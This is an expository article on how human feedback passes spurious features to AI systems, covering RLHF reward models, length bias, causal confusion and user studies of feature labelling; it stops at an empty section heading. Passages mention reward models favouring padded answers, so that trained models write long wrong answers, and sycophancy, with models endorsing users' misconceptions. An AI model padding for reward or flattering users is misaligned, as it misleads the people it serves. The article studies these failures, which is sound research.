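# Spurious feature selection in human feedback used to train AI systems

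## What is a spurious feature, and how can human feedback carry one?

Spurious feature selection in human feedback is an error in which a person training an AI system passes on, knowingly or not, a cue that has nothing to do with the task, and the system comes to rely on it. Many of these people are non-expert trainers, who have no background in machine learning but may know the task itself very well. Examples include a nurse who helps build a hospital's forecasting tool and a paid rater of chatbot answers.

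Answer length is a common spurious feature. A company shows raters two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The raters rightly prefer correct and complete answers, which tend to be longer. Answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025). The raters' choices therefore fit a preference for long answers as well as a preference for correct ones. A model that learns from these choices can end up writing long answers, including wrong ones, even though no rater made a mistake.

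A feature is a measurable property of an input that a model can use, such as a word, an object's weight or the length of an answer. A demonstration is a recorded performance of a task from which a system learns what to do. An event is something that happens at a particular time in a recording or demonstration, such as the click of a lid, and that a model can treat as a signal. A label is the answer that a person attaches to an example, such as "spam" or "not spam". A preference label is a person's choice of the better of two outputs or behaviours. A reward model learns from many of these choices to score any output, and developers then train a second model to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

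### Spurious by which standard?

A spurious feature goes along with the right answer in the training data but is not part of what makes it right. The difficulty is deciding what makes an answer right. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Machine-learning researchers seldom apply that rule. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 publications and found 12 that relied on causality. Far more used practical criteria. In 126, a correlation counted as spurious because it fails on new data, and in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task. In others, the reason was that a human would not use it or that it does social harm.

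The two most common complaints about spurious features give us the standards that matter most for human feedback. A feature is spurious by the stability standard if it stops predicting the right answer when conditions change, and by the intent standard if the trainer did not intend it to count.

Applying either standard takes judgment. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation survives every imaginable change of conditions, so somebody has to decide which changes matter. Intent depends on how the trainer understands the task. Their example is a photograph of a person posing with a freshly caught fish, from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. The official label is "tench", the name of the fish, and for that label only the fish is relevant, but the photographer would probably have said that the picture was of the angler.

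Data alone cannot show which features are spurious, as Eisenstein (2022) demonstrates with a toy example in *Informativeness and Invariance*. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise if the reviewers happen to like pizza. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentence as praise, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. It is also easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who would use "amazing" as a complaint. Yet both words would look the same in a table of correlations. A word can also affect the verdict without correlating with it. If half of all praise and half of all complaints used negation, "delicious" would predict nothing, although changing the word would still change the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious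 Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) further argues that, in language tasks, the right label often does depend on features that researchers call spurious.

Developers hope to get knowledge of the subject from trainers, so when a trainer is wrong, the data may contain nothing to correct the mistake.

A feature's presence in the data is also different from a model's reliance on it. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) give the example of bird feeders, which often appear in photographs of hummingbirds and are therefore a correlated feature. They call the feeder spurious only once a classifier has learned to treat it as a sign of hummingbirds, and harmful once the classifier answers "hummingbird" for a picture of a feeder with no bird. Their usage is narrower than most, but the distinction is useful because feedback can contain a spurious feature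 that no model ever relies on.

Answer length shows how far the two standards can differ. Some researchers treat length as spurious by definition; *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists it among the factors with no causal influence on the true reward. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that whether length is spurious depends on the question. In their view, someone who asks for an explanation fit for a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) aims to remove the effect of length, but leaves open whether human preference is independent of it.

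Suppose readers everywhere keep rating detailed answers higher, so length keeps predicting the better answer. Length is then not spurious by the stability standard, but it is by the intent standard, because the developer wanted to reward detail, not word count. Conversely, suppose a tutoring company wants long explanations, tells its raters so, and later sells the model to a service for drivers, who want one sentence. Length is then spurious by the stability standard, because it no longer predicts the right answer, but not by the intent standard, because the company meant to reward it.

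In the first case, padding is often itself a change of conditions, because once a model writes for length, the long answers are no longer the detailed ones and the correlation between length and detail breaks. This brings the standards closer together, but it happens after training, when the feedback has already been collected.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a spurious feature mathematically. They treat each feature as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not vary with it when the prompt and all the other listed features are held fixed. Otherwise, it is "structurally relevant". The classification therefore depends on which features are listed. Length may be spurious if the list includes a measure of completeness, but if it doesn't, length stands in for completeness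 and counts as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition may classify length as relevant wherever it correlates with the true reward.

### Three routes from trainer to model

Human feedback carries an error most directly when the trainer explicitly says that an irrelevant feature matters, or that a relevant one does not. Bell and Wang mention the supposed link between the phase of the moon and psychiatric cases as an illusory correlation. If developers ask a nurse who believes in this link what to include in a forecast of admissions, the nurse may well list "full moon".

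A judgement is swayed when an irrelevant feature changes the trainer's label, rating or choice without anyone naming the feature, whether or not the trainer notices. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that raters may unconsciously associate longer answers with better ones. A tired rater with two answers of equal substance picks the one that looks more thorough. Agreement can also sway raters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that people sometimes prefer an answer that endorses a user's misconception to a truthful one.

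Confounded feedback is correct, but it fits an irrelevant feature as well as it fits the relevant one. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly every successful attempt approaches the mouth from the front, so "get closer to the mouth" and "move further towards the back of the head" agree on almost all the examples. A system that learns the second rule will carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient. A formula that included the right goal produced the preference labels, so this error did not require human bias. It is usually called "causal confusion", which means that a learner relies on something that correlates with the demonstrated action or stated preference but does not cause it.

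The same feature can enter feedback in all three ways. A reward model can learn to favour length because the rating guidelines wrongly call longer answers better (a naming error), because padding impresses the raters (a swayed judgement), or because the good answers happened to be long (confounded feedback). These problems need different remedies, because better guidelines do not help raters who are unaware that length is influencing them, and even perfectly careful raters cannot separate length from quality if the two always occur together in the examples.

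### What each form of feedback leaves open

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes feedback that evaluates, instructs or describes. People can name the wrong feature when they describe a behavior, and an irrelevant feature can sway them when they evaluate one. Feedback may concern a whole performance or, as *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, a single state, action or feature. A broader target contains more features that might explain the verdict.

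| Form of feedback | Example | Naming error | Swayed judgement | Confounded feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature label: a statement that a feature indicates a class | "The word 'refund' indicates a complaint" | Open | Closed: the trainer judges no example | Mostly closed: the statement singles out one feature |
| Marked event | Pressing a key when the lid clicks | Open: the trainer may mark an irrelevant event | Open if the mark also serves as a reward | Open: a light may come on at the same moment |
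| Demonstration | Driving a car round a course | Closed: the trainer names nothing | Open: an irrelevant cue may alter the performance | Open |
| Correction | A new answer, or "ignore the background" | Open if it concerns the model's reasons | Open if it concerns the answer | Open, above all if it concerns only the answer |
| Preference label | Choosing answer A over answer B | Closed | Open | Open |

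The forms of feedback in the table involve a trade-off. The more trainers can say about their reasons, the less the system has to infer, but the more it depends on the trainers being right about those reasons. Some corrections give only the right answer, while others also say what to ignore. If the background is irrelevant, "Ignore the background" rules out one wrong explanation that a corrected answer alone would not, though it doesn't rule out the others.

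### The Bradley–Terry model

Preference labels need a rule that turns choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(y is preferred to y′, given x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, and y and y′ are the two answers. The function r gives the reward, a number for how good the rater finds an answer to that prompt. P is the probability that the rater chooses y. The sigmoid function σ converts the difference in reward between the two answers into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. If the reward for y is higher by 1, it is about 73 per cent, and if higher by 3, about 95 per cent. Tien and colleagues apply the same rule to whole sequences of a robot's movements, adding up the reward of every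 step.

Nobody observes r. The reward model is an approximation to it, r_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training looks for the θ that minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) )

with y_w for the answer that won, y_l for the one that lost, and the sum running over all the pairs. Each term shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 points to every answer to a given prompt changes none of the probabilities. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain, the data can therefore at best determine the gap between two answers to the same prompt. The formula also leaves out the rater's reasons. If the correct answer is also the longer one in every pair, a reward for length can rank the pairs as well as a reward for correctness. Lamparth and colleagues stress that preference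 data can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from a relevant one, and that a larger sample does not by itself solve this problem.

Swayed judgements get into r in a different way. The model treats a rater's choice of the worse answer as random error, so it cannot account for a consistent preference for long answers. The fitting procedure therefore attributes that preference to r, as though length were part of quality. Tien and colleagues present a diagram in which some features determine the reward, others only correlate with those features, and human bias and noise act directly on the label. In this diagram, confounded feedback comes from the correlation between features, and swayed judgement comes from the bias.

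### Which data would tell the routes apart?

Ordinary preference labels cannot show whether length itself sways raters or whether the longer answers also tend to be better in other ways, because longer answers win more often in both cases. Comparing answers that differ in the suspect feature and little else helps distinguish the two.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to build pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrites an answer to exaggerate a feature such as length, for instance by padding it with redundant phrases. It then rewrites the answer again to produce a matching plain version, so that both show the marks of machine rewriting. People and reward models judge the same pairs. If people choose the padded version, length is swaying them. If people are indifferent or prefer the plain version, but the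 reward model scores the padded one higher, the model's preference more likely comes from confounded feedback. This inference holds only if the judges resemble the people who supplied the original labels, since a careful panel's choices are weak evidence of how hurried raters chose a year earlier. Padding suits this test better than real elaboration because it adds no information, so a preference for detail cannot explain the choice.

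*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* pairs answers that have similar content but different lengths, and answers that have different content but similar lengths. The second kind of pair matters because a judge who ignores length might also ignore content. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the general terms "invariance test" and "sensitivity test" for these two checks. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, and a sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should flip the correct label.

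Which raters judge which pairs also matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask their own specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. Such data make it hard to tell whether jargon makes an answer better or whether the answers with jargon mostly went to people who like it. They prefer to address this by assigning prompts and answers to raters at random, or by deliberately varying chosen features.

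A naming error needs a different check because the trainer's claim is explicit. The developers can compare the claim with outcomes, for example by checking whether admissions rise at full moon in records that the nurse did not select. They can also compare it with the trainer's own labels, since a person may insist that a feature matters but never use it when labeling.

A cheaper method is to ask raters why they chose as they did. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) attaches these reasons to preference labels to separate the feature that drove a choice from those that accompanied it. A true reason such as "because it is correct" rules out length as the cause. But a rater who was swayed by length without noticing will also write "because it is correct", and a rater with a mistaken theory of good answers will write down that theory. Asking for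 reasons therefore introduces errors in naming the feature, which preference labels alone avoid.

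## Which features do non-experts pick when asked directly?

In experiments with feature labels, a person states that a feature indicates a class. These experiments give the most direct evidence of how often trainers name the wrong feature and how much it matters. Most involve sorting text by topic, because anyone who can read can judge whether a word belongs to a topic.

Feature labels are attractive because people can give them quickly. In *InterActive Feature Selection* (2005), Raghavan, Madani and Jones timed eight people, who took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document. *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances* (2006) describes the same experiment more fully. If people judge words well, a few minutes of judging words could replace hours of labelling documents.

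### How a feature label enters a classifier

A simple text classifier represents each message as a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, and training gives each word a weight. With a dozen labelled messages and thousands of words, many words will match the message labels by chance, so without feature labels there is little basis for relying on "hurricane" rather than "Tuesday".

The simplest way to use a chosen feature is to rescale the data. Raghavan and colleagues multiply the values for the chosen words by 10. Their classifier, a support vector machine, draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, which also keeps its weights as small as possible. A word with larger values can separate the classes with a smaller weight, so the boundary depends more on that word. In their worked example, one document contains the first of two words once and the second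 twice, and the other document has the reverse. The two words start with weights of equal size. If the trainer picks the first word, rescaling makes its weight ten times the other's. Its values are also ten times larger, so each occurrence has a hundred times the effect on the classifier's output.

Raghavan and colleagues avoid multiplying the unchosen words by zero, because people overlook useful words. This limits the harm when a trainer misses a relevant feature. An irrelevant feature the trainer picks is still multiplied by ten, although the labelled examples determine which class it indicates.

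Raghavan and Allan (2007), in *An InterActive Algorithm For Asking And Incorporating Feature Feedback*, add pseudo-documents. For each word that the trainer labels, they create an artificial document that contains only that word and belongs to the class that the trainer named. If "hurricane" indicates an on-topic article, then the training data gain an on-topic article that consists of "hurricane". For such a document, training tries to satisfy

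r · w + b ≥ 1

where w is the weight of the word, b is a constant that shifts the boundary, and r is the number that stands for the word in the artificial document. A smaller r calls for a larger weight, so r controls how much the trainer's statement counts. Training can also break the condition and pay a penalty. Raghavan and Allan divide that penalty by the number of words that the trainer has labelled, which makes one wrong word in a list of thirty cheaper to ignore than one in a list of three.

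In simulations, pseudo-documents helped little on their own. A third method, which gives provisional labels to unlabelled documents containing the chosen words, helped more. However, one badly chosen word can put the wrong label on many documents at once.

Researchers developed these methods around ideal feature labels chosen by a program. Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, designed one for the imperfect labels that people give. It builds on logistic regression, which uses an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. Ordinary logistic regression fits one curve to all the training data, while the locally weighted version fits a new curve for each new message and gives more weight to training messages that resemble it.

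Wong and colleagues let feature labels alter the resemblance. For a new message x and a class c, they calculate

s(x, c) = (total for words in x linked to c) − (total for words in x linked to other classes) / (M − 1)

where M is the number of classes and each total adds up the numbers that represent those words in x. The higher s is, the closer the training messages of class c move to the new message. Suppose the trainer has linked "shuttle" to Outer Space. When a new message mentions a shuttle, the Outer Space training messages gain influence over the verdict, even if none of them contains the word.

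Wrong labels work in the same way. One person in the experiment highlighted "asking", presumably in a phrase like "asking $50". Linking "asking" to Things For Sale would also make "I'm asking about my knee" more likely to be classified there. But the link affects only messages that contain the word, and the curve must still fit the training messages, so the other evidence can outweigh it.

### Information gain and the "oracle"

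To score people's choices, researchers need something to compare them with. The usual measure is information gain, which expresses how much the presence or absence of a word reveals about the class:

IG = Σ_c Σ_τ P(c, τ) log [ P(c, τ) / ( P(c) P(τ) ) ]

Here c is the class, and τ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if absent. P(c, τ) is the share of documents with that combination. If the word is independent of the class, P(c, τ) equals P(c) P(τ), so every logarithm is zero and the gain is zero.

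Information gain favours common words, so a low score can mean that a word is rare rather than misleading. With two classes of equal size and logarithms to base 2, a word that occurs in every document of one class and none of the other has a gain of 1. A word that occurs in 40 per cent of one class and 10 per cent of the other scores about 0.09. A word that occurs in 2 per cent of one class and never in the other scores only 0.01, even though every document containing it belongs to the same class.

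Researchers use this measure to build what they call a feature oracle, a program that uses the correct labels of the whole collection to rank every word by information gain and returns the highest-ranked words. The ranking reflects only how words correlate with classes in one collection of documents. Some of the top words may be as spurious as "pizza" in Eisenstein's example, so a person who disagrees with the oracle has not necessarily made an error.

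Raghavan and colleagues compared the eight people in their study with an oracle on five sorting tasks, such as telling baseball messages from hockey messages. They mixed the oracle's top 20 words with lower-ranked ones and showed people the words one at a time. Of the words people marked as relevant, 58 per cent were in the top 20, and people marked 65 per cent of the top 20. For a classifier given 50 labelled documents, the corresponding figures were 35 and 38 per cent.

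One participant had no background in finance and kept confusing articles about company earnings with articles about acquisitions. She still missed only six of the 20 words that help identify earnings articles and wrongly picked five others, and her choices sped up the classifier's learning. Recognising that "shares" helps to tell financial articles apart is evidently easier than sorting the articles. However, five of the eight participants were graduate students in computer science, and all eight chose from words a program had shown them.

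### What 43 people highlighted

Wong and colleagues removed both advantages. They recruited 43 people, most of them students, and excluded computer science students and anyone with a background in machine learning. Each person saw 24 messages from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, with six from each of four groups labelled Computers, Things For Sale, Medicine and Outer Space. They had twelve minutes to highlight whatever they thought would help the computer label future messages. They could mark single words, phrases, punctuation, or words from different parts of a message.

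Participants marked about 32 features each. About 60 per cent were single words that the classifier already used, and the rest were new. Wong and colleagues scored each feature by its information gain and its relatedness to the topic. They measured relatedness with ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, "horse" and "cow" score 0.89, and "pencil" and "cow" score −0.01.

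| Type of feature in the study by Wong and colleagues | Example | Average number per person | Information gain | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word already in use | "sale" | 19.4 | 0.040 | 0.280 |
| Common word that the classifier had dropped | "asking" | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.412 |
| Phrase | "space shuttle" | 6.0 | 0.048 | 0.394 |
| Separate words together | "cold" with "flu" | 4.1 | 0.011 | 0.359 |
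| Feature with punctuation | "for sale" with "$" | 2.7 | 0.056 | 0.243 |
| All features from participants | | 32.3 | 0.035 | 0.308 |
| The oracle's features | | | 0.078 | 0.231 |

The features people chose had less than half the information gain of the oracle's, but they were more closely related to the topic. Part of the difference in relatedness comes from the scoring, because Wong and colleagues gave a multi-word feature the score of its best word, and the oracle picked only single words. The difference remains when only single words are compared, since the single words people chose scored 0.280 for relatedness.

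Features that paired two words, such as "cold" with "flu", were closely related to their topics but had the lowest information gain of all, probably because two given words seldom occur in the same message. Features with punctuation showed the opposite pattern. A dollar sign, for example, is a good clue to an advertisement, but databases that record how ideas are related link it only weakly to selling.

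Across all the features, relatedness and information gain rose together, so Wong and colleagues propose that an interface could suggest words related to the topic. Their data support this only weakly, since relatedness accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in information gain.

Wong and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well the classifier did with these labels. The score combines the share of messages assigned to a topic that belong there with the share of the topic's messages that the classifier finds. On average, the participants' labels raised the score, but by less than the oracle's labels did. The new features that people invented added slightly to the gain.

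Some people's labels made the classifier worse than it would have been with no feature labels, which the average does not show. This happened with both the locally weighted method and a support vector machine that combined rescaling and pseudo-documents, but the locally weighted method affected fewer people this way, and its worst losses were smaller.

The support vector machine was also harder to tune. A parameter, r, sets how much the trainer's words count, and Wong and colleagues chose its value by testing different ones on another 24 labelled messages. The support vector machine's score varied widely with r, while the locally weighted method's score was steadier. A naming error therefore does more harm when developers have too few labelled examples to find out how far to trust the trainer.

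### "Writes", "bell" and "famine"

The oracle's top word for Medicine was "writes". None of the 43 participants chose it.

Wong and colleagues do not say why "writes" predicts Medicine. Usenet programs often introduced quoted messages with a line such as "Smith writes:", so the word probably marks replies, and people reply more in a medical discussion than in a list of things for sale. If so, the oracle's feature reflected how people used the newsgroups, whereas the participants were looking for features related to medicine.

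By the intent standard, "writes" is spurious, because nobody who asks for messages about medicine means messages that quote other messages. By the stability standard, the answer depends on the texts being classified. All the messages came from the same four newsgroups and the first 23 days of April 1993, so "writes" predicted Medicine as well in the test as in the rest of the collection. On web pages or in a doctor's letters, it would probably have stopped predicting Medicine, while "cold" with "flu" would have remained useful.

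Participants were told to help the computer label future documents. They missed a good answer in "writes" if those documents would come from the same newsgroups. For documents from elsewhere, they were right to pass over it and the oracle was wrong. The experiment could detect only a failure to pick words that were useful within the same newsgroups. The oracle also had an advantage because it calculated information gain over the entire collection, including the test messages. Some of the gap between 0.035 and 0.078 may therefore reflect quirks of the collection that people would have had no reason to name.

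Raghavan and Allan give a clearer example of an accidental association. They used news reports that had been machine-translated into English, and the translation program regularly turned "Nobel" into "promises bell". This made "bell" a useful sign of articles about the Nobel prizes. Raghavan, who knew the collection, marked the word as relevant to the topic, but a paid annotator with a political science degree did not. Marking "bell" as relevant helps only while the program keeps making this error.

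The annotator did make a real naming error on the same topic when she put "famine" among the words that indicate other subjects. The articles covered the 1998 prizes, and the economist Amartya Sen won that year for work that included the study of famine. The annotator could not have guessed from the topic's name that the word was relevant.

People can also reject a feature because they do not know what it measures. In the earlier experiment by Raghavan and colleagues, the abbreviation "ct" was a strong sign of articles about earnings, because it stood for "cents". One participant judged it irrelevant or unclear, and understood it only when she read the articles. Raghavan and Allan responded by showing each word in four passages from the collection. They reasoned that somebody who takes "ct" for Connecticut will not think to click on a link for an explanation.

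### Crowd workers and computer scientists

The first results with feature labels looked better than later ones, perhaps partly because of who took part. In 2011 Burr Settles introduced DUALIST, a program for training text classifiers interactively, and reported that people could build nearly state-of-the-art classifiers in a few minutes. The five people he tested it on were all computer science researchers. *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers* (Settles and Zhu, 2012) repeated the experiment with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

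Users of DUALIST can label documents and words that the program selects, and can volunteer words of their own. Settles and Zhu compared DUALIST with two simpler versions in which people labelled only documents. In one, the program chose the documents whose classification was least certain, and in the other it chose them at random. After removing spammers and sessions with technical faults, they had 73 people who sorted science messages into four subjects and 98 who sorted film reviews into positive and negative.

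The old result held up on the science messages, where people with the full program had trained significantly better classifiers after about four minutes than people who could label only documents. On film reviews there was no significant difference, and the full program seemed to do slightly worse than the version that chose documents the classifier was uncertain about. But the best quarter of the full program's users did much better than users of the simpler versions.

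Settles and Zhu looked for what these people had done differently. Many users volunteered no words, while a few volunteered dozens. On film reviews, each volunteered word was associated with a rise of about 0.2 percentage points in final accuracy, or about 6 points for 30 words. Labelling words the program suggested made no measurable difference on either task. On the science messages, the number of volunteered words did not matter once Settles and Zhu controlled for other behaviour, but there was weaker evidence that spreading the labels evenly over the four subjects helped.

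The study does not show that asking people to volunteer more words would help. The workers chose how many words to volunteer, and those who volunteered many may have been more careful or better informed. Settles and Zhu suggest that the helpful habits may reflect good intuitions. If so, telling everybody to volunteer 30 words would not give them those intuitions. Volunteering may still help in itself, because people may be surest of the words that come to mind unprompted.

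The analysis also doesn't establish how many of the volunteered words were spurious. In one of its examples of useful knowledge, a user labels "oscar" as a sign of a positive review. The word probably correlates with praise, since reviewers mention prizes when a film might win one, but it also occurs in "this will win no Oscars". Higher accuracy on similar reviews cannot show whether the user supplied a relevant feature or one that only happens to correlate with praise in those reviews.

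### Choosing features for a robot

People already know what words mean, but a robot's features are often harder to interpret because they come from cameras, joints and microphones. Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2018), in *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, asked 30 people on a university campus to help a robot sort groceries into produce, snacks, cans and jars, and drinks. The robot could record 84 features. Of these, 48 described the robot's own position and posture, three described the noise in the room, and 19 described the object's location or orientation. Only 14 described the object's colour, size, shape, texture or weight.

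Bullard and colleagues tried five ways of asking people which features matter. Ten people ticked the features they thought useful, and another ten crossed out those they thought useless. A third group of ten picked three example objects for each class, and a program inferred the relevant features from those examples. Half of this group then also ticked features, and the other half crossed them out. Bullard and colleagues had to exclude one person's data from the third group, which left nine people who chose examples, four of whom also ticked features.

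Bullard and colleagues then trained classifiers with 12 examples and with 100, and tested them on 1,000 images. With 12 examples, automatic selection of features was no better than using all 84, since a program cannot find reliable patterns in so little data. The features people ticked gave significantly lower error than either. Ticking also did better than crossing out features or choosing examples. Bullard and colleagues describe ticking as better than every other approach, but its lead over the two mixed approaches was not statistically significant, and only four or five people used each of those.

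With 100 examples, the advantage over automatic selection disappeared. Ticking features, choosing examples and selecting automatically performed about equally well, and all three still beat using every feature.

The statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. Bullard and colleagues trained ten classifiers for each of the ten people who ticked features and counted these as 100 results. Using ten training samples helps show how much the results vary by chance with the data, but still only ten people chose the features.

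Ticking useful features worked better than crossing out useless ones, even though both tasks ask for the same information. Bullard and colleagues leave the reason open, but it may be how each task treats features that people overlook. An overlooked feature is left out when people tick useful features, but kept when they cross out useless ones. Leaving out overlooked features may help because 70 of the 84 features were of little use for telling a lemon from a tin of soup.

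These results were better than those in *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection* (Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz, 2016), an earlier study of human-robot interaction (HRI). Online workers chose from 16 features, and the robot used those that at least half of the workers picked. For unpacking groceries, the workers' choices did as well as automatic selection. For emptying a dishwasher, which required telling bowls, cups, pitchers and plates apart, their choices did worse on average than using all the features.

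The list of features may have been part of the difficulty. When Bullard and colleagues asked what other features would help, the workers mentioned shape, weight, material and whether the object had a handle. A handle is an obvious way to tell a pitcher from a bowl, but the robot did not measure handles, so the workers had to choose among indirect measures such as the volume of the smallest box that would hold the object. The list also had fewer irrelevant features to remove, since 12 of the 16 described how the object looked.

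To test whether the meaning of the features mattered, the 2018 study surveyed 48 people online. Each person ticked useful features for three tasks: playing the video game Pacman, steering a robot through a crowd, and telling fire, smoke and heat reflections apart in thermal images. Bullard and colleagues compared the features that at least half the people ticked with a set that published work had used successfully. The two sets largely agreed for Pacman, where the features included the number of ghosts, and for the crowd, where they included each pedestrian's speed. They did not agree for the thermal images, where the features were statistics such as the skewness and entropy of pixel brightness.

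Bullard and colleagues conclude that people can select useful features only if the features make sense to them. That is plausible, but the survey is a weak test of it because it measured agreement with a published set of features and trained no classifier on people's choices. Other sets could also work. The set for thermal images, for example, included both the variance and its square root, the standard deviation, so somebody who chose only one would have lost almost no information but still counted as disagreeing. Also, only one of the three tasks had obscure features, and few people have ever looked at a fire through a thermal camera, so the unfamiliar task may have misled them as much as the unfamiliar statistics did.

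### When it helps to ask

Asking people to pick features directly helps most when labelled examples are scarce. In experiments by Raghavan and colleagues, asking about words during the first ten rounds of training produced nearly all of the benefit for one news topic. With 1,000 labelled documents, a classifier that used the whole vocabulary did better than one restricted to the oracle's best words. By then the classifier could learn from the data which words to ignore, so restricting it to a short list only removed useful evidence.

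The contents of the list also matter. In *Supporting Feature Engineering in End-User Machine Learning*, McCallum and Fiebrink (2019) asked 17 students and staff to build a program that recognised five gestures made with a phone. Participants had 20 minutes and could choose from 202 features, all of which came from the phone's motion sensors. They could read a description of each feature, watch its value change as they moved, retrain the program and try it out.

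The features they chose gave significantly lower accuracy than using all 202, and lower accuracy than sets a program had chosen by information gain. Many features on the grocery robot's list had nothing to do with groceries, so discarding most of the list helped. Every feature on the phone's list related to movement, however, and the participants lost accuracy by keeping too few. They mostly kept features they already understood, such as averages, and hardly tried the rest. This is the less noticeable kind of naming error, in which the trainer treats a relevant feature as irrelevant.

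Ten of the 17 said they had completed the task to their satisfaction, and five more were happy with some of their gestures. McCallum and Fiebrink acknowledge that these people may have had low standards or cared about something other than accuracy. Either way, satisfaction with the result is poor evidence that a trainer chose good features. Developers can check the choice on examples the trainer has not seen, as McCallum and Fiebrink did with a separate set of recorded gestures. This check would have exposed the missing features here, but not "writes", which would also work on any test data from the same newsgroups.

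## Which events do people mark as relevant when they demonstrate or reward?

Some features, such as the weight of a tin of soup, stay the same throughout an example, so a trainer only has to decide whether they matter. Events begin and end, so the trainer also has to get the timing right. A two-minute recording from five sensors has 31 possible selections of sensors and, if the start and end fall on whole seconds, 7,260 possible spans of time, or about 225,000 combinations. Many of these would work equally well, but a trainer can pick the right sensor at the wrong moment, which cannot happen with a feature that never changes.

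In some systems, the trainer marks events on a recording. Other systems infer which event the trainer meant from the timing of a button press.

### Marking a meeting in a recording

*a CAPpella* (Dey, Hamid and colleagues, 2004) is a system that lets people teach a room to recognise a situation and respond to it. The paper gives the example of a worker who wants the lights to come on and a note-taking program to open whenever she has a meeting. She would struggle to define a meeting, but she can hold one while the system records it.

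An overhead camera, a microphone, a switch on the phone and a reader for electronic tags collect the data. Software turns the data into streams, such as the number of people in the room, where they are, how loud it is, whether anyone is talking and whether the phone is in use. The system also logs what the worker does, such as switching on the light. Afterwards she watches the video beside a timeline of the streams, ticks the streams she considers relevant, and marks when the meeting began and ended. She repeats this for a few more meetings over the following days or weeks.

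The program joins the ticked streams into a single sequence, with one value from each stream at every instant. It builds two statistical models from this data, one of a meeting and one of no meeting. Every second, it decides whether a meeting is taking place by checking which model better fits the last ten seconds of data.

A wrongly ticked stream therefore becomes part of the definition of a meeting. Suppose everybody sat by the window in the training recordings and the worker ticked the location stream. A meeting at the other end of the room would then fit the meeting model badly, however much people talked. If she didn't tick the talking stream, two people reading in silence might pass for a meeting.

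Dey and colleagues first tried the system themselves on 90 partly scripted recordings. After they had marked 15 one-person meetings, which took place by telephone, and 15 two-person meetings, it recognised 93 per cent of new one-person meetings and 80 per cent of new two-person meetings. Accuracy levelled off after about six demonstrations.

The researchers then recruited 14 people aged 18 to 60, including actors, students and special education teachers, but no computer scientists. After a five-minute introduction, each person marked three recordings of one-person meetings and three of two-person meetings, without feedback on their choices. The resulting models classified 67.2 per cent of the one-person test recordings correctly and 55.5 per cent of the two-person ones. Half of the test recordings showed meetings, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

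The participants worked under worse conditions than Dey and colleagues, so poor choices of events may not be the only reason for the drop. They marked three recordings of each kind when about six were necessary, and the recordings showed strangers in an unfamiliar room. Their simpler interface also applied one start time and one end time to every stream, whereas Dey and colleagues had been able to mark separate spans in each. Dey and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar recordings may have made people's choices more random. However, they report only the accuracy of the models, not which streams and times people chose, so the study does not show which events the participants wrongly included or left out. For a fairer comparison, Dey and colleagues could have marked the same three recordings themselves in the simpler interface and trained a second set of models on them.

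The only description of people's choices comes from an earlier trial of paper mock-ups with three users. They marked the relevant parts of a scene in which someone talks to a friend, switches off the light and leaves for lunch. One user marked only transitions, where a reading changed. Another marked only intervals in which a reading stayed the same, and the third marked both. Dey and colleagues had expected people who watched the same recording to mostly agree on what made it a meeting and when it started and stopped. Three people are too few to refute this, and the mock-ups displayed the data in different ways, which seems to have affected what people marked.

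Designers can also choose a misleading event before any user is involved. In a second test, a CAPpella learned from five demonstrations to log when somebody took medicine, with about 98 per cent accuracy. The sensors detected the person picking up the bottle, and Dey and colleagues assumed that anyone who picked it up also took the medicine. They acknowledge that a sensor for the bottle's weight would have been better. If someone picked up the bottle, read the label and put it back, the log would contain a false entry, however carefully the user had marked the demonstrations.

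### Confusing events with states

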